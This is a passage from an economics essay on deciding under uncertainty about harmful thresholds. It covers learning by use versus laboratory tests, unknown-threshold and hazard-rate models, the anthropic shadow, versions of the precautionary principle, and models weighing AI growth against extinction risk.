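which is positive when μ is below 1.9 / 3.9, or about 0.49. With μ = 0.4, people lose 0.2 on average in the first period, but they expect to gain 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 in the second. They should therefore adopt a technology that they would have rejected if they could learn nothing. The January 2024 draft prints this cut-off as (1 + δ)b / (d − δb), which would be about 0.90, but the payoff in its own proof gives d + δb in the denominator. The misprint doesn't affect the argument, and Gans (2025), the published version, reaches the same general conclusion.

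Irreversible use is riskier because people who discover harm cannot undo what they have already adopted. They should adopt fully at once only if μ is below b / ((1 + δ)d − δb) = 1 / 4.8, or about 0.21. Above that, they should begin with partial use and expand if no harm appears. With μ = 0.3, for example, the best starting level is about 59% of full use. The draft puts the upper limit for this cautious start at 0.42, but under its own payoffs, never adopting is better once μ exceeds about 0.37. The prospect of learning thus makes optimists more careful and some mild pessimists willing to try the technology.

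Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which people can find the harm without using the technology. The table compares learning from use with a perfect laboratory test that takes one period, for the same values of b, d and δ.

| How people learn | They can stop using it | They cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| They don't | Adopt below 0.33 | Adopt below 0.33 |
| From use | Adopt fully below 0.49 | Adopt fully below 0.21, partly up to 0.37 |
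| From a perfect laboratory test | Adopt now below 0.33, otherwise wait for the result | Adopt now below 0.21, otherwise wait for the result |

When μ = 0.4 and use is reversible, learning by using the technology is worth 0.34, but waiting for the laboratory result is worth 0.54 because it avoids the expected loss in the first period. The argument for rapid adoption therefore applies only where no comparable laboratory test exists.

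Learning also helps little when there is no alternative to switch to. Gans notes that by the time a harm appears, the dominant way of building AI may have advanced so far that changing to another is very hard. Nuclear power had a similar problem, because military needs shaped the early choice of designs more than safety did. Gans therefore favours public funding for several approaches to AI, even while one is dominant.

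### A harm that ends all later choice

Gans mostly has in mind harms that a society survives, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. In the reversible case, discovering such a harm lets people avoid a second period of it, which adds δμ(d − b) = 1.8μ to the value of full use. A catastrophe that ends all later choice removes this 1.8μ, because nobody can act on the discovery. A plan to use the technology and stop if it proves harmful is then worth the same as a plan to use it regardless.

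Let D be the total loss if the technology is harmful. Adopting it is then worth 1.9(1 − μ) − μD, so people should adopt it only if μ is below 1.9 / (1.9 + D). With D = 2, the loss in Gans's example if people stop after one period, the cut-off is the same 0.49. It falls to about 0.02 with D = 100 and about 0.002 with D = 1,000.

People who survive learn that this much use was not fatal. In Guillouet and Martimort's model, this good news makes caution more worthwhile, because people can still avoid a tipping point they have not yet crossed.

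Learning from use still has some value if a smaller harm tends to come first. Suppose a dangerous technology sometimes causes a survivable harm of size 2, early enough for people to stop, and otherwise causes a catastrophe of size 100. If the smaller harm comes first half the time, the cut-off for going ahead rises from about 2% to 3.6%. If it comes first nine times out of ten, the cut-off is about 14%. For someone who puts the danger at 10%, the decision to go ahead would depend on how likely the smaller harm is to come first.

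Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting doesn't carry over directly either. In their model, the bad news would arrive even if nobody used the technology. But if a catastrophe can happen only once somebody builds a certain kind of AI, 40 years without that AI or a catastrophe are no evidence about whether it is safe, so μ stays at 20%. Waiting then helps only through the research people do in the meantime. The disaster in their illustration is also much milder than extinction. It costs each affected sector one to five times its output, and half the sectors can switch back. Yet they get the 20% by doubling AI experts' median estimate of existential risk, partly to cover lesser misuses.

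Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, concludes that the reason to pause is to learn during the pause, so people who can't do so should continue unless they are very worried. This is reasonable if the harm is survivable. But when the loss is 100 times the gain from one period of use, anyone who puts the danger above 2% is worried enough to hold back, even if they would learn nothing from a pause.

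### What a laboratory can show

Laboratory results carry over to the world when the process under study works the same way in both. Gans says testing before release is common for drugs, building codes and the safety of physical products. Such testing works less well when people change their behaviour in response to the product. For instance, generative AI may discourage students by making their work harder to assess, but over time it may also give them new ways to learn. A short trial could pick up the first effect and miss the second. Economic Policy's summary lists misinformation, disruption to education and job losses as harms that are hard to assess without releasing the technology.

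By the same standard, laboratories are well suited to finding out what a model can do, because its ability to find a flaw in a program or explain how to grow a dangerous virus doesn't depend on how millions of people react to it. It is much harder to find out in advance how many people would misuse that help and how quickly defenders would adapt.

Loss of control is harder to classify. Testers can watch AI agents in a closed environment, but the results are informative only if the agents would act the same way outside it, with real tools and in larger numbers. Testing a capable agent also involves using it, so the test itself can be dangerous, as in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting adds no such risk.

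Some harms that appear only in use are also hard to reverse. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even if it became clear that they were harming students' learning. In Gans's model, partial use is often the best choice in this situation, and the practical question is then how much use is enough.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study limited releases, which they call beta tests. In their model, a release to m users produces useful information with probability

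(m / κ)ᵅ

where κ is the number of users that would guarantee it, and α, which is below 1, sets how quickly the chance rises with the first users. Suppose κ is a million. With α = 0.5, a release to 10,000 people has a 10% chance of being informative. With α = 0.1, the chance is 63%. Small trials are therefore much more attractive for harms that show up among the first few users than for those that need a crowd. Even an informative trial leaves some uncertainty, because the long-run effects may differ from the early ones.

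Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator first decide whether a new AI system needs a limited release, and then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. They would give the regulator this decision because they assume that developers tend to underestimate the harm to others. Companies sometimes limit releases voluntarily. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model, which Guerreiro and colleagues describe as a way to learn about the risks before wider use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn".

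A limited release is safer than a full one in this model because harm is proportional to the number of users. That assumption is plausible for misinformation or damage to education, but it fails if one user with a biological weapon could cause the catastrophe, or if the AI system could cause it without any user's help. A release to 1% of the population might then carry much more than 1% of the risk, and the first sign of harm might come too late to withdraw the system.

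## Learning where the threshold lies by moving towards it

Sometimes no trial can locate a threshold without crossing it. Diekert (2017), in *Threatening thresholds*, compares the problem to blowing up a balloon. Anyone who has burst a few balloons knows roughly what size is safe, but the only way to learn how much air a particular one can hold is to keep blowing. Each breath that doesn't burst it shows only that it can hold that much.

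After someone stops blowing up a balloon, it may be safe at its present size or it may still burst. Economists have modelled both possibilities, and the models lead to very different advice.

### Two models of an unknown danger

In a *hazard-rate model*, each level of an activity carries some chance of catastrophe per year, and people run that risk for as long as they stay there. In an *unknown-threshold model*, by contrast, anyone who reaches a level unharmed can stay there safely for ever. The economist Murray Kemp studied an early version of this model in 1976, in which someone must decide how fast to eat a cake of unknown size.

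The hazard-rate and threshold models can give the same risk for a single step, but they differ over a long stay. At a hazard of 2% a year, the chance of avoiding disaster is 36% over 50 years and less than 2% over 200 years. If the threshold is fixed and crossing it causes harm immediately, a traveller who has reached 5 safely can stay there for 200 years at no risk. Diekert considers the threshold model more realistic for most natural resources, because in the usual hazard-rate models disaster comes eventually even if people stop using the resource altogether.

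A hazard rate makes more sense when part of the danger comes from outside. *Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002) compares the cases for coastal groundwater, where heavy pumping can let in seawater. If the managers know the critical water level, they should keep the water above it. The size of the damage then doesn't affect their plan, because the damage never happens. If they don't know the critical level, the expected damage affects how far they should let the water fall. If chance events such as the spread of nearby pollution can also ruin the aquifer, no rate of pumping is safe. In some such models, the best policy is to pump faster and collect the benefits while they last.

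With an unknown threshold, the right place to stop also depends on where people start. Suppose that crossing causes a loss of 50 in the running example instead of 100. A step is worth taking if its chance of crossing is below 1 in 6, which is true below level 4. Someone who starts at 0 should go as far as 4 and stop. But someone already at 6 should stay there, because going on is too risky and going back would not reduce the risk. Tsur and Zemel call such a range of stopping points an equilibrium interval. Two towns with identical aquifers and beliefs may both be right to hold their water at different levels if one had pumped more before anybody noticed the danger.

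### How a safe step changes the odds

The calculation in the running example works for any prior. If F(s) is the prior chance that the threshold lies at or below s, the chance that a step of size d from s crosses it is

[F(s + d) − F(s)] / [1 − F(s)]

The shape of the prior determines whether this chance rises or falls as people advance. The table gives the risk of the next unit for the running example and two alternatives. One is an exponential prior with a mean of about 4.5. The other is a heavy-tailed prior in which the chance that the threshold lies beyond any level x above 1 is 1/x.

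| Level reached safely | Equally likely from 0 to 10 | Exponential | Heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 17% |
| 6 | 25% | 20% | 14% |
| 7 | 33% | 20% | 13% |
| 8 | 50% | 20% | 11% |

In the running example, where the threshold must lie below 10, each safe step makes the next one riskier. Under the exponential prior, a safe step leaves the risk of the next step unchanged. Under the heavy-tailed prior, a traveller who gets far learns that the threshold may well be much further off, so the next step becomes safer. Three people with these priors could watch the same uneventful rise and disagree about how it changed the risk of the next step, if at all. The rise can't settle their disagreement because it is compatible with all three priors.

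When the risk per step falls, judging one step at a time is also misleading. With the usual gain of 10 and loss of 100, the step from 5 to 6 is worth about −8 under the heavy-tailed prior. Yet a plan to go from 5 to 40 is worth about +12 on average, although it ends in catastrophe seven times out of eight, because travellers who get far collect many gains. The plan looks good only because the loss is just ten times the gain from one step. If the loss were 1,000, the traveller would have to plan more than two billion steps for the average to be positive. Diekert, and Liski and Salanié, exclude such cases by assuming that the hazard never falls as the level rises.

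People may also suspect that there is no threshold. Suppose they give this a 30% chance, and otherwise think the threshold equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10. If they have not crossed a threshold so far, the next unit carries an 11% risk at level 5 and a 16% risk at level 8. By level 8, the chance that there is no threshold has risen to 68%. The next step therefore becomes more dangerous even as the threshold becomes less likely to exist.

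### Experiment once or never

Diekert calls this *affirmative learning*. A step shows whether the new level is safe, but not how near the threshold is. Diekert finds that a single owner should experiment at most once, and then considers several users who share a resource.

Suppose that a further step isn't worth the risk today. Staying put teaches the owner nothing, so tomorrow's choice will be the same as today's, and the owner should stay put for good. If a step is worth taking, on the other hand, splitting it up doesn't make it safer. Let S(x) be the prior chance that the threshold lies beyond x. The chance of getting safely from s to a halfway point m, and then from m to the end point e, is

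S(m)/S(s) × S(e)/S(m) = S(e)/S(s)

Two half-steps are as risky as one full step under any prior, because the halfway point cancels out of the calculation. Going in stages postpones a possible disaster, but it also postpones the benefits. Diekert proves that delaying the benefits matters more than delaying the disaster whenever the last stage is worth taking.

In Diekert's worked example, the owner's payoff in each period is the square root of the amount used, and crossing the threshold destroys the resource for good. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 10, and each period counts for 95% of the one before, an owner at level s should move once, to

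(10 − 0.05s) / 2.85

if that is higher than s. An owner who starts at 0 should therefore jump straight to about 3.5, at a 35% risk of destroying everything, and never take another risk. An owner who starts at 2 should also go to about 3.5, which carries an 18% risk. Anyone above 3.45 should stay put. Owners who already have a valuable safe level stand to lose more and gain less, so they should experiment less.

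This is a weak argument for haste, because the only advantage of moving quickly rather than gradually is that the benefits arrive sooner. Someone who cared little about when they arrived would lose little by going slowly. Diekert also admits that few real resources follow the pattern of one increase in use followed by either collapse or permanent stability.

### When several small steps are better

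Splitting a step reduces the risk if people learn something useful on the way. Suppose the traveller gets an instrument after the first half-step from 5 that can detect any threshold within the next half-unit. Only the first half-step is then dangerous, and the total risk of crossing falls from 20% to 10%. Ecologists look for signals that could similarly show how far away a threshold is.

Small steps also help when the damage depends on how far the traveller overshoots the threshold. Suppose that the damage is 100 for each unit of overshoot, and that the traveller stops as soon as harm appears. The chance of crossing the threshold between 5 and 6 is 20%, whatever the step size. A full step that crosses it goes half a unit too far on average, so the expected damage is 0.2 × 50 = 10. With two half-steps the expected damage is 5, and with ten equal steps it is 1.

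Diekert finds that a gradual approach is best only if what remains after crossing the threshold falls steeply enough as the overshoot grows. In 1991, the economist Rafael Rob reached a similar result for firms that add capacity without knowing how much customers will buy. They should expand gradually because building far too much costs them more than building slightly too little several times. AI could resemble this case if people can still contain a system that is barely capable of escaping their control. If even the first such system could do unlimited damage, smaller steps would not reduce the harm from crossing.

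Limits on speed also force repeated steps. If Diekert's owner can move at most one unit per period, getting from 0 to the final level takes four periods. The owner also stops slightly lower, at 3.46 instead of 3.51, because each safe level reached along the way gives the owner more to lose.

People can learn more about where the threshold lies when they can undo a crossing. If 5 is safe and 6 turns out not to be, the threshold must lie between them, and a test at 5.5 would narrow the range further. Groeneveld, Springborn and Costello (2014), in *Repeated Experimentation to Learn About a Flow-Pollutant Threshold*, study a pollutant whose damage a manager can repair at some cost. They find that the best series of experiments may cross the threshold several times before the manager stops, which would be impossible if the first crossing were fatal.

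Staying put is safe in these examples partly because people control the level exactly. In *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points* (Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues, 2026), the reserves of a resource also rise and fall by chance. As long as the reserves stay above their record low, the manager runs no immediate risk and learns nothing about where the threshold is. But a dry year can push the reserves to a new low even if nobody extracts anything. In one of the paper's solutions, the manager lets the reserves grow to a certain level before extracting, which leaves some protection against bad luck.

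### An unknown threshold in the climate

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds an unknown temperature threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. Crossing the threshold permanently changes how the climate behaves. As in the running example, the policymaker learns that there is no threshold at the temperatures already reached. The possibility of tipping lowers the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C and raises the optimal carbon tax by an amount that grows over time. An earlier version, *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), put the increase in the near-term tax at up to 45% in its main simulations.

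The threshold affects the tax in two ways. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide makes a crossing slightly more likely, and the expected harm from this is proportional to the total loss a crossing would cause. The tonne would also remain in the air after a crossing, when it might do more or less damage than before. The best tax therefore depends on both the chance of crossing the threshold and the kind of change that would follow.

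Policymakers in this model learn over many periods, which seems to contradict Diekert's rule. Diekert attributes the difference to two of the exceptions above. An economy can't replace all its power stations and factories at once, which limits the size of each step, and the damage grows with the overshoot.

A fixed threshold may also give people little reason to cool the planet after the peak. *The optimal carbon tax with a tipping climate and peak temperature* (Wiskich, 2019) finds that the possibility of tipping leads to a long stay at the peak temperature, with emissions recovering shortly before and during that period. This resembles the running example, where retreating from 5 to 4 gains no safety. In both cases, the advice is good only if a temperature or level that has done no harm so far is safe.

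### When a catastrophe may already be under way

Liski and Salanié argue that this condition often fails, because harm takes time to appear. They define the *legacy of the past* as the probability that earlier steps have already set off a catastrophe, given that it hasn't happened yet. If F is the prior chance that the threshold lies below the highest level ever reached, and p is the chance of getting this far without a catastrophe, the legacy is

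π = 1 − (1 − F) / p

When crossing the threshold causes immediate harm, the absence of harm so far means the threshold has not been crossed, so p equals 1 − F and the legacy is zero. Unknown-threshold models usually assume this. Liski and Salanié read hazard-rate models as assuming a legacy of one, because those models treat the catastrophe as already on its way. Most real situations lie somewhere between these two cases.

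A high legacy can make people either more careful or less. The skater on thin ice, for example, may already have caused a crack without hearing it. If falling in near the shore is much less dangerous than falling in further out, the skater should turn back, and the more likely a crack is, the stronger the reason to do so. If the water is equally deadly everywhere, turning back does not reduce the harm from an existing crack, so a skater who is almost certain that the ice has cracked has little reason to be careful and may as well enjoy the time left.

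Liski and Salanié make this precise by working out what one more unit of the activity costs:

Δ/(Δ + r) × [(1 − π) · h · D + π · D′]

Here r is the rate at which people discount the future, Δ is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives once somebody has set it off, and h is the hazard rate for one more unit. D is the damage from a catastrophe, and D′ is how much that damage grows if the level is one unit higher when it strikes. Another unit puts the whole of D at risk if people haven't yet crossed the threshold, but only adds D′ if they have. A higher legacy therefore shifts the weight from h · D to D′. This makes the planner fatalistic and leads them to go further if D′ is smaller than h · D, but makes them more cautious if it is larger.

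They illustrate both cases with an epidemic that could overwhelm a health system. A planner who mainly wants to protect the economy would let infections rise to 50 on the model's scale if sure that no collapse was on its way, and to 110 if sure that one was. A fast rise in infections before the planner takes over raises the legacy, which leads the planner to accept more infections.

A planner who mainly wants to save lives does the opposite. In a simulation that starts from 230 infections, this planner orders a strict lockdown at once and keeps it longer if the legacy is higher. As time passes without a collapse, the legacy shrinks, and the planner gradually lets infections return to 230. Reducing infections first makes sense here because a collapse does less harm when fewer people are ill.

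Diekert also considers delay but concludes that an owner should experiment once or never. In that model, the owner cannot reduce the damage from a catastrophe that has already been triggered, so it affects the plan only by making the future less certain. Liski and Salanié's planners can reduce the damage by lowering the level in time, so they may stop, wait until the legacy has shrunk, and then experiment again.

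Liski and Salanié suggest that different beliefs about the legacy could explain why Sweden responded to Covid-19 more leniently than Finland and Norway. Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, argued that nobody could really contain the virus, which amounts to believing in a high legacy. But the policies alone can't confirm this explanation, because a strict lockdown fits both a planner who thinks the catastrophe is still avoidable and one who thinks it is probably coming and wants to limit the deaths.

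### What a quiet period is worth

Guillouet and Martimort study a similar delay, but in their model the catastrophe ends everything, and nobody can make it milder. In the simplest version, there is a chance q that people have already crossed the tipping point, and if they have, the catastrophe arrives at a rate of Δ per year. The chance of surviving for t years, if they don't cross it later, is

1 − q + q·e^(−Δt)

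After t quiet years, the chance that they have already crossed is the part of this sum that comes from surviving in spite of having crossed:

q·e^(−Δt) / (1 − q + q·e^(−Δt))

Suppose q is 0.2 and Δ is 0.5, so the harm takes two years to arrive on average. After one quiet year, the chance of having crossed the threshold is 0.12 / 0.92, or 13%. After five quiet years, it is 2%. If the harm instead takes 20 years on average, the chance is still 19% after one quiet year and 16% after five. Five quiet years are therefore strong evidence that the threshold hasn't been crossed only if the harm tends to arrive quickly.

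Guillouet and Martimort identify three effects on how people should act. The *irreversibility effect* is a reason to go slowly while the tipping point may still be ahead, since crossing it permanently raises the danger. The *pseudo-learning effect* means that surviving gives people more reason for caution. The *end-of-support effect* gives them less reason for caution as they approach the highest level at which the tipping point could lie, because they become almost sure that they have already passed it.

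In one of their simulations, the tipping point has a 90% chance of being at 0 and a 10% chance of being at 10. People who ignored the danger would move at a pace of 2. If they knew that the tipping point was at 10, they would start at 0.59. If they are uncertain, they should start at 1.85, because it is probably too late for caution to help. After surviving about five periods, they are convinced that the tipping point is still ahead, but their early speed has brought them closer to it, so they should then move more slowly than people who had known its location from the start.

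In this simulation, the end-of-support effect changes the final pace before 10 by only about a millionth. The effect is much larger if the tipping point could lie anywhere up to some maximum. As people approach that maximum, their best pace returns to what it would be if they ignored the danger. This fatalism depends on people being unable to save anything by slowing down once they have crossed the tipping point. If they could still prevent the catastrophe or reduce its damage, believing they had crossed could be a reason to stop at once.

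How strongly a period without harm suggests safety also depends on how fast people reached their present level. Suppose a traveller is sure that 5 is safe and goes on to 7, and that any harm still arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year. In the running example, the chance that the threshold lies between 5 and 7 is 40%, however fast the traveller moves. The table gives the chance that a traveller who has seen no harm has still crossed the threshold.

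| Time from 5 to 7 | On arrival at 7 | After one quiet year at 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 12% | 7% |
| Two years | 30% | 20% |
| Six months | 37% | 26% |

On the ten-year journey, most crossings would have caused visible harm long before the traveller reached 7. Harm from even the earliest crossing has only six months to appear on the six-month journey, so survival on arrival hardly changes the original 40%. Going slowly gives harm time to appear before the next step, which is useful if people can still repair or limit it.

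AI development currently looks more like the six-month journey. If AI has advanced much faster since the summer of 2026, as Amodei reports, the most capable systems have existed for only a few months. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence that they can't cause one quickly, but it is very weak evidence about harms that would take a year or more to develop, such as a gradual loss of control.

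### Whether survivors can trust their record

People can look back on a quiet period only if they survived it. In 2010, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued that this makes the historical record a biased guide to extinction risk. They called the missing part of the record the *anthropic shadow*.

For example, suppose a disaster strikes half of all planets like Earth, and that only a tenth of the planets it strikes end up with anyone to study the past, while all the others do. Among planets with such observers, the disaster has struck 0.05 / 0.55, or 9%. Observers who took their own records at face value would greatly underestimate how common the disaster is. The bias is worst for the deadliest disasters, because they leave the fewest observers.

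Taken to its limit, this argument implies that if nobody would survive the catastrophe, a quiet period is no evidence about whether people have crossed the threshold. Anyone able to ask after five years must have had five quiet years, whether or not people had already crossed it, so the chance of having crossed would stay at 20% instead of falling to 2%.

An older thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie suggests why this goes too far. A firing squad of 50 expert marksmen shoots at a prisoner, and they all miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. In 2024, the philosopher Teruji Thomas argued that the anthropic shadow does not bias estimates of catastrophic risk in the way its proponents believe.

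Counting survivors helps to locate the disagreement. Imagine 1,000 civilisations, each with a separate 20% chance of having crossed a threshold, and suppose that those that crossed are destroyed at a rate of 0.5 a year. After five years, the 800 that didn't cross are still there, along with about 16 of the 200 that did. Only 2% of the survivors have crossed, which matches Guillouet and Martimort's formula, so the formula already accounts for the fact that only survivors can look back.

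Now suppose that all 1,000 civilisations face the same threshold, so either all of them have crossed it or none has. There is an 80% chance that all 1,000 survive and a 20% chance that only about 82 do. If a civilisation may treat its own survival as evidence that survival is common, its chance of having crossed is again 2%. If it may use only the fact that somebody survived, the chance remains 20%, because some civilisations survive in either case.

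The lower figure is more convincing for people who were already alive when the five years began. They could have calculated in advance that they would have a 92% chance of dying if they had crossed the threshold, and they survived. The question is harder for disasters in the distant past that would have prevented anyone from existing. Both sides agree when the threshold is fixed and the harm is immediate, because anyone alive at level 5 can be sure that the threshold is higher.

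Researchers can sometimes avoid the problem by using evidence that doesn't depend on human survival. Craters on the Moon, for instance, record asteroid impacts whether or not anyone on Earth lived through them. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom used the age of the Earth in a similar way. If cosmic disasters often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that had formed early. Earth formed fairly late, so Tegmark and Bostrom concluded that such disasters probably destroy a planet like Earth less than once in a billion years.

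## What the precautionary principle tells a decision-maker to do

Most of the calculations so far require a probability of crossing the threshold. Governments often have to decide before anyone knows that probability, and many then appeal to the *precautionary principle*, the idea that people should guard against serious harm even while the science is unsettled. EPRS (2015), the European Parliament's research service, notes that the principle has no universally accepted definition and that experts disagree about how to decide when it applies. Three versions are common, and they lead to different advice about measuring first.

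### Three versions of the principle

The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. It does not let governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

Under the precautionary principle, farmers around the shallow lake can't refuse to cut their run-off just because nobody has proved at what point the water turns murky. They can still argue that the cuts would cost more than the harm they are likely to prevent, or ask for a survey first if it is quick and the lake is unlikely to turn in the meantime, because that request rests on an estimate of the risk and not just on the lack of proof.

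Under a second version of the principle, decision-makers should combine restraint with research. Romano Prodi, then president of the European Commission, said in a 1999 speech that "provisional safety measures should be taken where scientific information is incomplete" (quoted in European Sources Online's *The precautionary principle, April 2000*, 2000). The Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) turned this idea into guidelines, which are listed in CORDIS's *Communication on precautionary principle now adopted*. Measures should be proportional to the chosen level of protection, and officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Officials should also review the measures as new data arrive and be able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence.

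In the running example, this means holding the level at 5 while a named body carries out the survey, then lifting the cap if the survey shows that the next step is safe. Without the review and the named body, nobody would be looking for the evidence that could end the cap. Gollier, Jullien and Treich's model is an economic interpretation of this version, but in their model the prospect of better science justifies more restraint only if people have certain attitudes to risk.

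The third version puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Under the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners issued in 1998, the proponent of an activity, "rather than the public, should bear the burden of ...". European law does this only in some cases. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. Authorities applying the principle may require a producer to prove that a product isn't dangerous, but only case by case. EPRS reports that most experts don't think the principle itself requires such a reversal.

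If the burden of proof is reversed, the proponent must pay for measurements before each step and may not proceed if the result is inconclusive. How much measuring this takes depends on the standard of proof. The imperfect test in the running example catches 80% of crossings and clears 90% of safe steps. One clear result lowers the chance of crossing from 20% to about 5%. If the tests err independently, two clear results lower it to 1.2% and three to 0.3%. A regulator who demands a risk below 1% therefore needs three clear results and will block about 27% of safe steps. Demanding certainty would block every safe step and leave the proponent no reason to pay for tests.

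### Does the principle forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle give no guidance at all. The argument runs as follows:

1. A strong version forbids any course of action that might cause serious harm, unless someone has shown that it is safe.
2. Restraint is also a course of action, and it might cause serious harm. Keeping a new drug off the market can kill the patients it would have saved, and closing nuclear plants can mean burning more coal.
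3. So a strong version forbids restraint as well as the activity, and people must do one or the other.

Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems to give advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. His argument doesn't apply to weak versions such as the Rio Declaration's, but he thinks these are close to trivial, because hardly anyone believes regulators should wait for certainty.

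The philosopher Daniel Steel replied in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014) by attacking the first premise. A usable version of the principle must specify how bad a harm must be and how much evidence there must be for it. Steel also requires proportionality, which has two parts. *Consistency* means that the version used to justify a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

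Suppose that staying at 5 has a 1% chance of causing a loss of 100, perhaps through an outside danger. A rule against any chance of losing 100 forbids both staying and stepping, as Sunstein predicts. A rule against chances above 5% allows staying but forbids the step, which has a 20% chance of causing that loss. Under the second rule, the decision-maker can choose, but the choice depends on the 5% cut-off, which somebody has to defend. If both options carried a 20% chance of the same loss, no cut-off could separate them.

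Tobacco companies spent decades arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify regulation. A rule that only forbids this argument can still matter, so Sunstein's charge that it is trivial looks weaker.

Martin Peterson, another philosopher, made a more formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He takes the principle to mean that when two acts could lead to equally bad catastrophes, people should always prefer the act less likely to do so. This conflicts with the ordinary assumption that some reduction in the chance of catastrophe exactly makes up for a slightly worse result when all goes well.

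Suppose act A has a 2% chance of losing 100 and otherwise gains 10. Act B risks the same loss but otherwise gains only 9. By the assumption about trade-offs, there must be some lower chance of catastrophe at which B is exactly as good as A. (For someone who compares average outcomes, it is 1.1%.) But by Peterson's version of the principle, B is then better than A because it is less likely to end in catastrophe, which contradicts the assumption that they are equally good.

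The proof succeeds against anyone who would give up any benefit for the smallest reduction in risk. Few defenders of precaution hold this view, and the Commission's guidelines rule it out by requiring officials to weigh costs and benefits. But the more trade-offs a version of the principle allows, the closer it comes to ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a heavy weight on catastrophes. To be distinctive, the principle would need to give advice for cases where people can't compare the likelihoods at all.

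### Looking only at the worst case

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner advises choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as *maximin*. As a general rule this would be absurd, since it would stop people from crossing the road. Gardiner, who adapts an argument by the philosopher John Rawls, recommends it only under four conditions: people have no reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum they can guarantee, the other options have outcomes they can't accept, and the outcomes they are considering are realistic rather than far-fetched.

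Suppose the traveller at 5 knows that a threshold lies somewhere ahead but can't say how likely it is to be near. Stepping could lose 100, and staying guarantees 0. The first condition holds by assumption, the third holds if a loss of 100 would be ruinous, and the fourth holds if there is good evidence that the threshold exists. Maximin then favours staying, as long as the traveller is comfortable enough at 5 not to care much about gaining another 10.

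People often disagree about that last requirement. A town that can already feed itself from its lake may care little about a bigger catch, but a starving town would care a great deal. Gardiner's argument offers guidance only for the first town.

Taken strictly, maximin also favours restraint without measuring, which is odd. Suppose a perfect survey lowers the traveller's payoff by 1. Its worst outcome is then −1, when it finds the step unsafe. Staying without a survey guarantees 0, so maximin rules out the survey, however small the reduction. A test that can miss a crossing would not change the decision either, because the worst outcome of stepping after a clear result is still −100. Gardiner's second condition partly explains this, since someone who cares little about further gains has little use for information about how to get them.

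Measurement becomes useful again if the traveller can give a range for the chance of crossing. If that range is 2% to 40%, a traveller who judges the step by the top of the range should stay, because at 40% the step is worth −34 on average. The step becomes acceptable once research brings the top of the range below 1 in 11, even if the research doesn't produce a single agreed probability.

### Counting the cost of delaying AI

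In the running example, the only downside of staying put is missed gains. But some of the strongest arguments against slowing AI down are based on the claim that delay also does harm, because people die every day of diseases that advanced AI might help to cure.

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. In the simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year while people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Under these assumptions, people should keep using AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which is 10. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 years of average consumption.

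The answer depends on γ, the measure of risk aversion also used in Gollier and colleagues' model. With γ = 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, so they should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, extra consumption soon matters much less than staying alive, so people should stop after four and a half years, at a 4% risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should never start, because 10% divided by 2% is only 5.

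In a second model, people face the whole risk at once when they adopt AI. The table gives the largest extinction risk they should accept.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth a year and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

For people with γ of 2 or more, even unlimited wealth is worth only a small risk of extinction. Longer life is worth a much larger risk, because it doesn't lose its value as people get richer. With unlimited wealth and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls to about 3% if a lower discount rate gives future generations more weight. If AI also halves the death rate, it rises to 91%, because those generations would live longer too.

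The 91% applies to a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If a society waited ten years for a safer system, later generations would still get their longer lives. Jones acknowledges that delay may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and tests a six-month pause that lowers an annual risk of 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases, the pause does more harm than good, by up to about 0.4% of the value of the future. Its largest benefit is 3.27%, in a case where people discount the future little. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that most scenarios justify spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk, even if future generations count for nothing.

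Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are alive today. Bostrom likens building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) to a risky operation for an otherwise fatal disease. Without it, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would mean an average of 1,400 years. Launching it at once therefore raises life expectancy if

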